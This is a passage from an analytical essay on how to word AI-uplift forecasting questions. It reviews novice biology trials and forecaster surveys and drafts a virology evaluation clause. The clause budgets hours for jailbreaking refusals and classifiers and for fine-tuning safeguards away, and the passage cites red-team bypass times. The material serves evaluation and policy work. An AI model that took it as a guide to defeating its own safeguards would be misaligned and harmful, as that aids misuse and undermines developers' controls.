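| Significantly more people succeed at growing cells | 68.8% and 55.3% (P = 0.059) | NO |
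| The same, counting only people who kept up their attendance | 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025) | YES |
| The best estimate for a typical task is at least 1.25 times | 1.42 times | YES |

Under the first criterion, the resolution depends as much on the number of participants as on the model. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, a success rate of 17%, to pass the trial's statistical test. That is 2.6 times the rate without AI, so the question would have resolved NO even if AI had doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, which would have made a difference much easier to detect.

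The researchers also changed one of the success criteria. They had supplied only small volumes of the DNA needed to make the virus, so they cut the amount a participant had to produce to a fifth of the original figure. They did this after the last session, but before they knew which samples came from which group. The change seems reasonable, but a question writer who had copied the original threshold would have had to decide which one applied.

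### How well the novices used the models

Every participant took a four-hour course on using AI before Active Site assigned the groups. After that, the people in the AI group had to work out for themselves how to use it. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, although judging the health of cells is partly a visual skill. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, less than the AI Security Institute's lower cap of 2.5 million for a single cyber task.

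Hong and colleagues found no significant link between the number of tokens a participant used and success at growing cells, though their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit. They think effective use may require better prompting than participants learnt in the course. Some failures were due to errors by the models, which often suggested wrong sequences and materials in the DNA task. A novice had little chance of noticing these errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

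These findings leave two explanations for the poor result. The models may have lacked the practical knowledge the tasks required, or the participants may have failed to elicit it. A second study suggests that people often fail to elicit knowledge from models, at least with written questions.

### Novices with AI, and AI without novices

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten people without science degrees answered written questions, alternating between working with AI and with only the internet. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, worked on longer coding tasks under one condition or the other. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task but only an hour and a half for each VCT question.

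Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or roughly 3.4 times. A forecasting question on whether AI would make novices "four times as accurate" would therefore resolve YES on the odds ratio and NO on the ratio of the accuracies.

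On the 60 VCT questions in the study, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without, while the expert baseline was 22.2%. Novices with AI also scored higher than experts on a similar test about human pathogens (41.3% to 31.0%), but lower on one about molecular biology.

Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who were using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. The models reached those scores with a single prompt per question. Many novices would have scored higher if they had submitted a good model's first answer. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

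Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, was an exception. Novices with AI scored 27.8% on it, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working with a model over several rounds helps on more open-ended questions. This evidence is weak, because the study used only 18 of the exam's questions and a few participants had found some of them online.

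The finding about safeguards needs similar caution. According to the paper's summary, 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse. The results section describes them more fully as giving "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards". Participants wrote free-text reflections after each task, and AI annotators looked for signs of difficulty in them. The suggested topics included moments when a model was unhelpful or frustrating, so participants who kept running into refusals had an opportunity to mention them. But none of the topics was about safeguards, and some participants may have met a refusal, rephrased the question and not thought to mention it.

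It is also unclear how many people the 89.6% describes. Several percentages in the same passage fit a group of 77, but the study lists only 57 participants, so the researchers may have counted some people more than once. To find out whether safeguards hindered participants, a question writer should use logged refusals instead of participants' recollections.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers might deter misuse better with plausible but wrong answers than with refusals, since a user recognises a refusal and looks for a way round it. SecureBio's refusal-corrected scores leave out the questions a model declines, but they would count deliberate errors as a lack of knowledge. A forecasting question that used those scores could therefore resolve NO for a model that knew all the answers.

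### Changing one part of the budget

Neither study set out to define an elicitation budget, but their methods imply one.

| Part of the budget | Active Site trial | In silico study |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | From 1.5 to 13 hours per task |
| Training in AI use | Four hours | Some participants already had experience in testing or prompting models |
| Models | Leading models from three companies; GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added late | Several, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro; Claude Opus 4 added halfway |
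| Safeguards | Classifiers off | In place |
| Help with prompting | None after the course; outside contact blocked | Encouragement to use the models |
| Attempts | Unlimited within the eight weeks | Participants could revise their answers until time ran out |

More time would probably raise the AI group's result in both studies. Participants in the laboratory got further with AI than without it, and some might have finished in another month. On most of the computer-based tests, scores with AI rose as the session went on, while scores without it hardly changed. A question based on answers after 15 minutes would therefore have shown less uplift than one based on final answers.

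**Training and help with prompting** could matter more. Suppose an uplift question resolves YES if novices with AI score at least 50% on LAB-Bench. In the in silico study they scored 42.2%, so the question would resolve NO. If the organisers had told participants to submit the best model's answer unless they had strong evidence against it, the score could have come close to 60.5% with the same models and safeguards, and the question would resolve YES.

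Better prompting would have had less effect on the laboratory DNA task if the models didn't know the right sequences. Specialised software that checks sequences might have helped, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems designed to reduce such errors. They warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

The models also changed while the studies were running. Participants in the laboratory got GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end, so the trial can't resolve a question about either model. The results did not come out until February 2026, six months after the last session. A question about whether "current" models help novices therefore needs to specify whether "current" means at the start of the trial or at publication.

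Safeguards could not have caused the main result of the Active Site trial, because the classifiers were off and people with AI still did no better on the core tasks. Turning the classifiers on might have lowered the estimate for a typical task, but they might have blocked very little because the materials were harmless.

It is not entirely clear which safeguards were off. Hong and colleagues write that the models had no safety classifiers enabled. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a survey about the same trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues write that "some relevant models" had their biosecurity safeguards removed. These statements can both be true if only some of the models had classifiers to remove. Neither description shows that the models had lost their trained refusals, so a question that required a safeguards-off version could not resolve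 on this trial without more information.

Stronger safeguards could have changed the result of the in silico study, because AI made a large difference even with the existing ones. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stricter safeguards than its earlier models. Repeating the study with the better-defended models that AISI tested later in 2025 could produce a much smaller uplift, unless participants had help from someone who knew how to bypass the safeguards.

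A clause should have a separate line for **documents**. For the longest task in the in silico study, the organisers gave both groups the scientific paper describing the underlying method. The group without AI scored 58.2% and the group with it 53.4%, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers suspect that the paper removed much of the advantage of having AI, since nobody had to search for the method. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused parts of the task, so other explanations are possible. Still, uplift is the difference between the two groups' results, so giving the group without AI more help can change the answer to an uplift question.

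### Asking about capability and safeguards separately

In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts. It asked them to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and then how that risk would change under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

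According to *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. In another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when the institute added three mitigations: a requirement that companies keep the weights of leading models private, safeguards against jailbreaks, and a law requiring DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders.

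By these medians, the mitigations removed about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline. A single threshold question can't provide that comparison. If forecasters give a 30% chance that some model will pass a virology test, readers can't tell whether the other 70% reflects doubts about the model's knowledge or confidence in its safeguards. The institute's respondents assumed the capability and estimated how much the safeguards would help.

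But because the survey combined the three mitigations, the 0.4% doesn't show how much of the reduction respondents attributed to the AI companies' measures. They could have thought jailbreak protection nearly useless and screening very effective, or the reverse. Of the three, only private weights and jailbreak protection could affect a model's score.

The summary also defines the virology scenario only by the test result and does not specify whether the model has its safeguards on. This could change the forecast considerably, since attackers can get help from a public version much more easily than from one with its safeguards off. Two experts with the same beliefs about AI and biology could reasonably have given different answers because they pictured different versions.

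The same ambiguity affects the institute's most striking result. Most respondents expected AI to match the top team only after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, adds that this finding came from a separate study to establish how well people did on the test. Neither the summary nor the abstract specifies o3's safeguards, reasoning setting or number of attempts. o3 was publicly available, so the result is probably some evidence of what ordinary users could get, but a resolver would need to know the test conditions to be sure.

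The comparison with a team was also stricter than the usual comparison with individuals. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 beat 94% of individual expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. A question about "expert-level" performance should therefore specify the group of experts used for comparison as well as the elicitation budget.

### When forecasters predicted the trial

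The institute could check its respondents' predictions for the Active Site trial. Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts what share of each group in the trial would complete the core tasks. The last column below shows the second figure divided by the first.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
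| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest to the two success rates and virologists were furthest away, though Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between groups are noisy. The order is reversed for the ratio of the two rates, which is closer to what "uplift" means. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would finish, but their medians implied the smallest benefit from AI. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what individual respondents believed, but different forecasters could still do best on a question about the success rate with AI and on one about the improvement over the internet.

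Respondents to the two surveys erred in opposite directions. Those in the first predicted that AI would match experts on a written test years later than it did, while those in the second expected AI to help novices in a laboratory far more than it did. One benchmark and one trial are too few to establish a general bias, but a high VCT score is a poor reason to expect a YES on a question about a human trial.

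After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if the trial were repeated with newer models and 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate was 0.7%, so respondents thought a fivefold higher success rate in the laboratory would only about double the risk.

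They didn't expect such an improvement soon. Their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, 11% is eight or nine people, well short of the 13 needed for a significant result if five people again succeeded without AI. Even if that forecast was exactly right, a question on whether a repeat of the same size would find a significant benefit would probably resolve NO.

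The imagined repeats kept the design and tasks of the original and changed only the models. The forecasts therefore apply to novices with much the same training and time. They don't cover participants given a week of instruction or a specialist to write their prompts. The published scenarios in the institute's earlier study likewise vary what AI can do and which mitigations exist, but not how much effort it takes to elicit the capability.

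A survey could ask forecasters about the same model and threshold at several elicitation budgets. Suppose they give a 25% chance that a model can pass a virology test with one GPU-hour of fine-tuning, and a 60% chance with 100. Since a larger budget never lowers the best score, the difference of 35 percentage points is the probability they assign to the model needing more than one and at most 100 GPU-hours to pass. A forecaster who gives a lower probability for the larger budget has probably misunderstood the question.

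The survey could then repeat both questions with a stated mitigation in place. If the forecasts fell to 10% and 55%, forecasters would expect the mitigation to change the answer 15% of the time at the small budget but only 5% at the large one. These figures are invented, and people may be bad at estimating the effect of GPU-hours they have never used. The organisers could test that by including an older model for which the budget needed to cross the threshold is already known.

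## A complete elicitation clause, drafted and tested

A resolver needs every allowance in writing before anyone runs a test in order to resolve a question fairly. Metaculus lists careful specification among its principles, so that everyone understands "beforehand and afterward" which outcomes count. But Pfau guesses that 33% of AI questions on Metaculus and 66% on Manifold are ambiguous enough to shift his forecast by more than 10%. He notes that most questions about AI benchmarks do not specify whether a model may search the web or take a majority vote over several runs.

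### A clause for a virology question

The example question opens on 1 January 2027 and reads, "Will any eligible AI model score at least 70% on the Virology Capabilities Test?" It assumes the attackers are a small group with undergraduate science training and $10,000 for the whole operation. A writer who assumes different attackers would need different numbers.

1. Eligible models: any general-purpose AI model that the public could use or download at some time between 1 January and 30 September 2027. The tester records the exact version and the dates of the run.
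2. Access level: whatever a new customer can get, including any fine-tuning service, plus the weights if the developer has published them. Vetted accounts, stolen weights and safeguards-off versions do not count.
3. Fine-tuning compute: at most 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP on published weights, or $3,000 on a developer's service. Failed runs count towards the limit.
4. Data: text that anyone can get free or by ordinary subscription. The tester may not use biology question sets, material that experts wrote for the purpose, or output from a safeguards-off model.
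5. Expert hours: ten hours for getting past refusals and filters and 40 for all other work, by professional testers with no inside knowledge. Work done before the question opened counts. For a public bypass, only the time needed to find and apply it counts.
6. Inference spend: at most $5 per test question, at the developer's list price on the first day of the scored run. For published weights, the tester uses the market price of renting the hardware.
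7. Tools and scaffold: the same scaffold for every model, with web search and the ability to run code. It blocks pages that contain the test's questions or answers.
8. Attempts and selection: one submitted answer per test question, which the model may choose by majority vote within the $5. The score is the average of five full runs. Refusals and answers obtained by cheating count as wrong.
9. Held-out items: SecureBio picks 62 of the 322 test questions at random for preparation, and the tester scores the model on the other 260.
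10. Testers: an organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A developer's own test can support a YES but not a NO.
11. Evidence: the score, the number of refusals, the amount of each allowance used, and the score of an older reference model in the same set-up. An independent reviewer who has read the transcripts confirms that the test followed these rules. Nobody has to publish a bypass or a test question.
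12. Default rule: the question resolves YES if a qualifying test finished by 30 November 2027 reaches 70%. It resolves NO if an evaluator commissioned in advance spends all the expert hours on each of three eligible models and none reaches 70%. The three are the two highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 30 September and the highest with published weights. If a tested model's weights become public by 31 October, the evaluator tests it again. In all other cases the platform annuls the question.

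The threshold is 11 points above the best score published by September 2026, so no published result settles the question in advance. The evaluator has 43 weekdays between the last release date and the end of testing. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, so the evaluator has some room for delays if it works on the three models in parallel.

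The fine-tuning limit would be enough to train a model with 700 billion parameters on the 300 million tokens used in *Deep Ignorance*. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, reaching the limit costs about $3,000, which leaves the attackers most of their money for a laboratory. The clause also needs a dollar limit because a developer's service usually shows a price but not the amount of computing. Knowledge the model gains during fine-tuning counts, because an attacker benefits from it too, but practice on biology questions does not.

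The clause allows ten hours of jailbreak effort, a little more than the longest time AISI reported in 2025, which was over seven hours. The best safeguards of that year would probably have failed within the limit, but better ones might hold. The limit is in hours of professional work, which represent a much longer effort by less skilled people. Nobody knows how much longer, so this is the least certain number in the clause.

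Five dollars is generous for a written question, given that AISI's runs on long cyber tasks cost about $10 on average. Averaging five full runs reduces the effect of luck. A model with a true average of 69% could reach 70% up to 36% of the time in a single run, but only up to 22% of the time in the average of five. The reference model shows whether the 260 test questions are unusually easy and whether the set-up works. METR (2024) recommends the same check in its guidelines for eliciting capabilities.

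The description of the tester comes from the code's definition of an independent external evaluator. Evaluators often work with the companies whose models they test, so before the question opens, the writer should decide whether a fee for earlier work counts as financial dependence.

At an assumed $200 an hour, 50 expert hours cost $10,000. Fine-tuning adds $3,000 and the scored runs add at most $6,500, so the total is at most $19,500 per model, or $58,500 for three. SecureBio would also have to agree to provide its test.

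### Changes for a cyber question

For a cyber question, the writer can keep the dates, the access level, the fine-tuning limit and the default rule. The other fields change.

| Field | Cyber version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 40 unpublished hacking tasks in a dated version; threshold of 50% | A correction to the test environment could change the answer |
| Data | Public exploits and write-ups, but none about the scored targets | Attackers study the same material |
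| Jailbreak effort | Same hours, but the bypass has to last for the whole run | One blocked step can end a run |
| Inference spend | $60 per attempt | About the most that AISI paid for a run of up to 50 million tokens |
| Tools and scaffold | Security tools in a closed network; any scaffold without task-specific answers | Attackers can adapt their software to the job |
| Attempts and selection | Ten per task; one success is enough if an attacker could confirm it | An attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked |
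| Held-out items | Ten separate tasks for preparation | The tester can adjust the scaffold without seeing the scored tasks |
| Evidence | Also the score with cheating counted as success | Forecasters can see whether the scoring rule decided the answer |

The scored runs could cost up to $24,000 per model, nearly four times as much as in the virology test. The ten-hour limit may also be too high here, since AISI's experts got past one model's safeguards much faster for other kinds of misuse than for biology. A writer who expects similar cyber safeguards could set the limit at one or two hours, or add a second question with the lower limit.

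### Wordings that institutions have already published

A writer could borrow much of this text, but most institutions name kinds of effort without giving amounts. The EU code commits signatories to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". It lists possible methods, including fine-tuning, scaffolding and more test-time compute, and defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. Two experts could accept that definition and still disagree about whether 50 hours of work met it.

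Under the code, an evaluator can qualify with three years of work in a directly relevant field, which a resolver can easily confirm from a CV. Signatories also promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside evaluator's tests without permission. A forecasting platform could ask for the same promise, since a developer that saw the tests could fix a weakness before they were finished.

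The code's definition of "model" could change the meaning of a forecasting question. For risk assessment, the definition covers all the versions that together create the risk, including advanced ones with few or no mitigations. If a writer copied that definition, a version without safeguards would count, so stronger refusals could never produce a NO. In the code's comparisons between models, however, "model" means a single version.

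The outside evaluation described in the code may also never happen, which would leave a question that depends on it without a result. Signatories can go without it if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if they search early for a qualified evaluator and fail to appoint one.

METR aims to measure what a model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". A resolver can't check what is plausible, but METR's procedure includes a stopping rule that doesn't depend on counting hours. Testers fix failures on a development set until they have dealt with all the major types, or with the top five causes if new types keep appearing. A third party can read the transcripts to confirm that they did this.

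METR classes ethical refusals as "spurious" failures, which a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove. The tester may fix the problem and rerun the task, continue from the point of failure, or count the run as a success. Counting refusals as successes would overstate the score on a multiple-choice test. The invented chatbot from the opening example answers 36% of the questions correctly and declines a third, so it would score 69%, although it gets only 54% right with its safeguards off. A safeguards-off question that borrows this procedure should therefore allow only the first two options. None of the three suits a question about the deployed score, because they all remove the effect of refusals.

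In the guidelines, METR also asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. That declaration would be a useful addition to the evidence for a NO. METR describes its recommendations as reasoned guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on capability. This is correct, but it doesn't tell a resolver when to stop testing and resolve the question NO. The framework also lists nuclear and radiological risks as research categories, which are for capabilities that don't yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. A "CBRN" question that relied on OpenAI's tracked categories would therefore cover only chemical and biological risks.

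A question that borrows from this framework needs to name the version. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the company's foundation for managing the most serious risks. But OpenAI was rewriting the document by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new processes such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A resolver can check whether OpenAI approved a model, but the approval might not include a benchmark score.

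Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the most useful descriptions of attackers. Its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Its higher threshold concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. Question writers can match a budget to either group. The thresholds depend on whether AI would "significantly help" the first group or replace scarce expertise for the second, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide this.

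| Source | Operative phrase | Can a resolver check it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | "state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" | Only by asking experts |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | "at least 20 business days" | Yes, from the test records |
| METR | "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement" | No |
| METR | "top five causes of failure" | Yes, from the transcripts |
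| *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, quoting OpenAI | "any one-time capability elicitation" | Yes, but a low score does not establish a NO |
| Anthropic | "basic technical backgrounds" | Yes, as a description of the attacker |
| Anthropic | "significantly help" | Only through Anthropic's judgement |

OpenAI has also proposed common capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures. Perplexity would be a poor proxy for an uplift question because much of elicitation consists of the gains it misses.

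### Resolving a question when the results are secret

The virology clause relies on public access, so an independent evaluator can run the test without the developer's help. A safeguards-off question is harder to resolve, because the developer holds the model and may not want to publish what it can do. Test makers also keep hazardous questions private, so an outsider can't easily repeat the test.

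Resolving NO when nobody publishes a qualifying score takes little work and always gives an answer. But forecasters then have to estimate the chance of publication, which rewards them for studying a company's publicity plans as well as its models. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) discusses more generally how question wordings can direct forecasters' effort away from what the asker wants to know.

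Annulling a question avoids treating silence as evidence of safety, but it gives forecasters less reason to research the question. Suppose a day's research would improve someone's expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.20. If the question has a 70% chance of annulment, the expected improvement falls from 0.04 to 0.012, and most forecasters would spend the day on another question.

Missing data is a common reason for annulment even in easier subjects. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had a person check 100 of their 1,499 automatically written questions. Three had to be annulled, two because the named source did not publish the data. They estimate an annulment rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The rate for uplift questions would probably be higher, because companies have more reason to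 withhold uplift results than most of the data used to resolve ordinary questions.

Platforms that resolve questions automatically need to be especially careful. Bosse and colleagues used three AI agents as their main resolvers, and these agents would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. They found that the agents tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Such an agent could easily mistake a company's press release for a qualifying score.

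A named panel can resolve the question even when nobody has run the exact test. Forecasting researchers have proposed a "resolution council" of AI experts for such cases. One of their examples is whether someone with limited resources and the AI of 2020 could have built a superhuman player of the board game Othello that learnt only by playing itself. An elicitation budget raises the same kind of question. But their example resolves YES only if the panel is more than 95% confident, so a panel that was 90% sure would have to resolve it NO. For an uplift question, a threshold of "more likely than not" would be more even-handed.

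Forecasters then have to predict the experts' opinions, including their biases. The platform could reduce this problem by drawing panel members at random from a larger group after the question closes. It should bar members who see confidential results from forecasting. However, a panel with only public evidence may know little more than the forecasters.

With private confirmation, the developer or an outside evaluator tells the resolver whether the model passed, without publishing the score. This suits hazardous subjects and costs almost nothing. But forecasters can't check the answer, and company staff who already know it could profit in a prediction market. A developer might also agree to confirm only the results it likes. Before the question opens, the platform should therefore get a commitment to confirm either result, and it should bar anyone who can see the result from taking part.

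Anthropic's risk reports may eventually make this possible. Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request external reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers. With Anthropic's permission, a reviewer could confirm a single result to a forecasting platform. But the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out.

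The draft uses a commissioned test because it gives forecasters the best incentives. They know that somebody will run the test and publish the result either way, so they can concentrate on the models and the safeguards. The main drawback is that the test is expensive for a question that may attract only a few dozen forecasters. Forecasters also have to predict how good the evaluator is, because a weak team could use all its hours and still miss an easy bypass. For a safeguards-off question, the developer has to agree to provide the model and could later withdraw.

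If nobody can pay for a test, annulling a question about capability seems better than resolving it NO by default. That default is appropriate when the question is about publication itself, as in "Will OpenAI publish a score above 70%?" A panel is most useful for narrower disputes, such as whether a published test stayed within the data allowance.

### Five cases

We can illustrate the virology clause with a hypothetical model, M, that scores 74% with its safeguards off and 41% as deployed. We assume no other eligible model scores near 70%, because the question covers any model, and a single rival with weak safeguards could resolve it YES regardless of what M's developer did.

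Suppose M's developer strengthens its refusals in June. In spring, a professional could have found a general bypass in six hours and scored 72%, but nobody ran a qualifying test. In October, the commissioned evaluator needs 26 hours to find one but is allowed only ten. It scores 58% in that time, so the question resolves NO. That seems fair for the assumed attackers, although the June change removed none of M's virology knowledge. If someone had run a qualifying test in spring, the question would have resolved YES, and the later change in June would not have altered that.

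Suppose that before anybody has run a qualifying test, the developer replaces M with a version trained without hazardous biology. This version scores 48% with its safeguards off. Web search and fine-tuning on published papers raise its score to 66% within the budget, and the question resolves NO. With five more points it would have resolved YES, even though the tester had supplied some of the knowledge. The search allowance could easily decide a case like this, though search may help less on a test of tacit knowledge such as the VCT.

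In another version of events, the evaluator finishes testing the original M in November with a score of 58%, and the developer publishes the weights on 10 December. The answer remains NO because the testing period is over. A reader who saw only that answer would be badly misled, since anyone with suitable hardware could now remove M's refusals and score about 74%. If the developer had published the weights on 15 October, the evaluator would have had to test M again, and the question would probably have resolved YES.

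A developer might also announce that M has reached a "High" level in biology but give no score. The announcement would not affect the resolution, because the clause requires a score and a record of the allowances used. The question would still resolve on the commissioned test, or be annulled by the platform if the evaluator drops out. OpenAI made a similar statement about cybersecurity in September 2026, writing that Astra met its Critical threshold "with the right tools and access". Forecasters should take that statement into account as evidence that the model is very capable, but it does not include how many attempts the model had or what they cost.

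Finally, suppose M scores 64% in the commissioned test, and in January 2028 somebody releases a free scaffold that raises the score to 75% and costs a dollar per test question to run. The forecasting question stays at **NO** because it covers what testers could achieve by November 2027. Reopening it would leave forecasters without a final score for as long as people kept inventing scaffolds.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk* argues that developers face the same difficulty, because they probably can't find a test team to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, whose methods may improve greatly after release. It suggests forecasting those improvements and repeating the evaluation as conditions change. A platform could repeat the evaluation by opening a new question each year with the same test and budget. It could also pay another team to retest some models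 that had produced a NO, to see how often the original evaluator had missed something that was possible within the budget.

### Which mitigations can produce a NO

The table applies to a model that would pass the test if it had no mitigations. "Budgeted" refers to the virology clause above, and "safeguards-off" refers to a single test with no further training.

| Mitigation | Deployed score | Budgeted score | Safeguards-off score |
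|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | Only if it withstands ten hours of jailbreaking and any fine-tuning on offer | No |
| Input and output classifiers | Yes | Only if they withstand ten hours of jailbreaking and the weights stay private | No |
| Account vetting | Yes, if the public version is more restricted | Yes, if the public version's restrictions hold | No |
| Withheld weights | Not alone | Yes, in combination with strong safeguards | No, but a refusal of access can lead to annulment |
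| Data filtering | Yes | Yes, if search and fine-tuning do not restore enough knowledge | Yes |
| Unlearning | Yes | Possibly behind an interface; rarely with published weights | Yes, even if a little fine-tuning would undo it |

A clause can instead use the level a developer reports. If that level describes what the model could do without safeguards, stronger refusals should not lower it. Filtering might lower it, but the developer decides how much elicitation to try before announcing the result.

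### Linked questions

If the budgeted question resolves NO, readers can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or the evaluator ran out of hours. A set of three questions about the same named model, with the same test and threshold, would separate these explanations:

- The deployed question scores the product as a new customer finds it, without fine-tuning or attempts to bypass the safeguards.
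- The budgeted question uses the full virology clause.
- The safeguards-off question gives the tester a version without refusals or classifiers, and the same allowances for fine-tuning, data, inference and scaffolding.

The safeguards-off question has to include fine-tuning. Otherwise, a model that had undergone unlearning could fail it and still pass the budgeted question. If the questions have equal allowances, each should be at least as likely to resolve YES as the one before it.

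Suppose forecasters give the three questions probabilities of 10%, 35% and 60%. The 25-point gap between the second and third is the chance that the model is capable enough but its safeguards withstand attacks within the budget. The gap between the first and second, also 25 points, is the chance that the safeguards stop ordinary use but fail against the assumed attackers. If the developer announces a new classifier and the second forecast falls to 20% while the third stays at 60%, forecasters expect the classifier to make the safeguards substantially more likely to withstand those attacks.

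These comparisons work only if the three questions resolve under the same conditions. A developer that is free to refuse may provide the safeguards-off version only when it expects a low score, so the platform should agree on access with the developer in writing before opening the questions.

Testing three models for all three questions would cost up to about $130,000, compared with $58,500 for the budgeted question alone, though the evaluator could save money by sharing some of the work across questions. Asking three questions would also divide forecasters' attention. If 90 people would answer one question but only 30 would answer each of three, the random error in the average forecast would grow by about 70%. Several of the uplift questions described earlier had fewer than ten forecasters.

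A platform can limit the loss by presenting the set on one page and asking everyone for all three probabilities. If it expects fewer than about 20 forecasters or can't get a version of the model with its safeguards off, it would probably do better to run only the budgeted question and ask forecasters whether they doubt the model's knowledge or expect its safeguards to hold.
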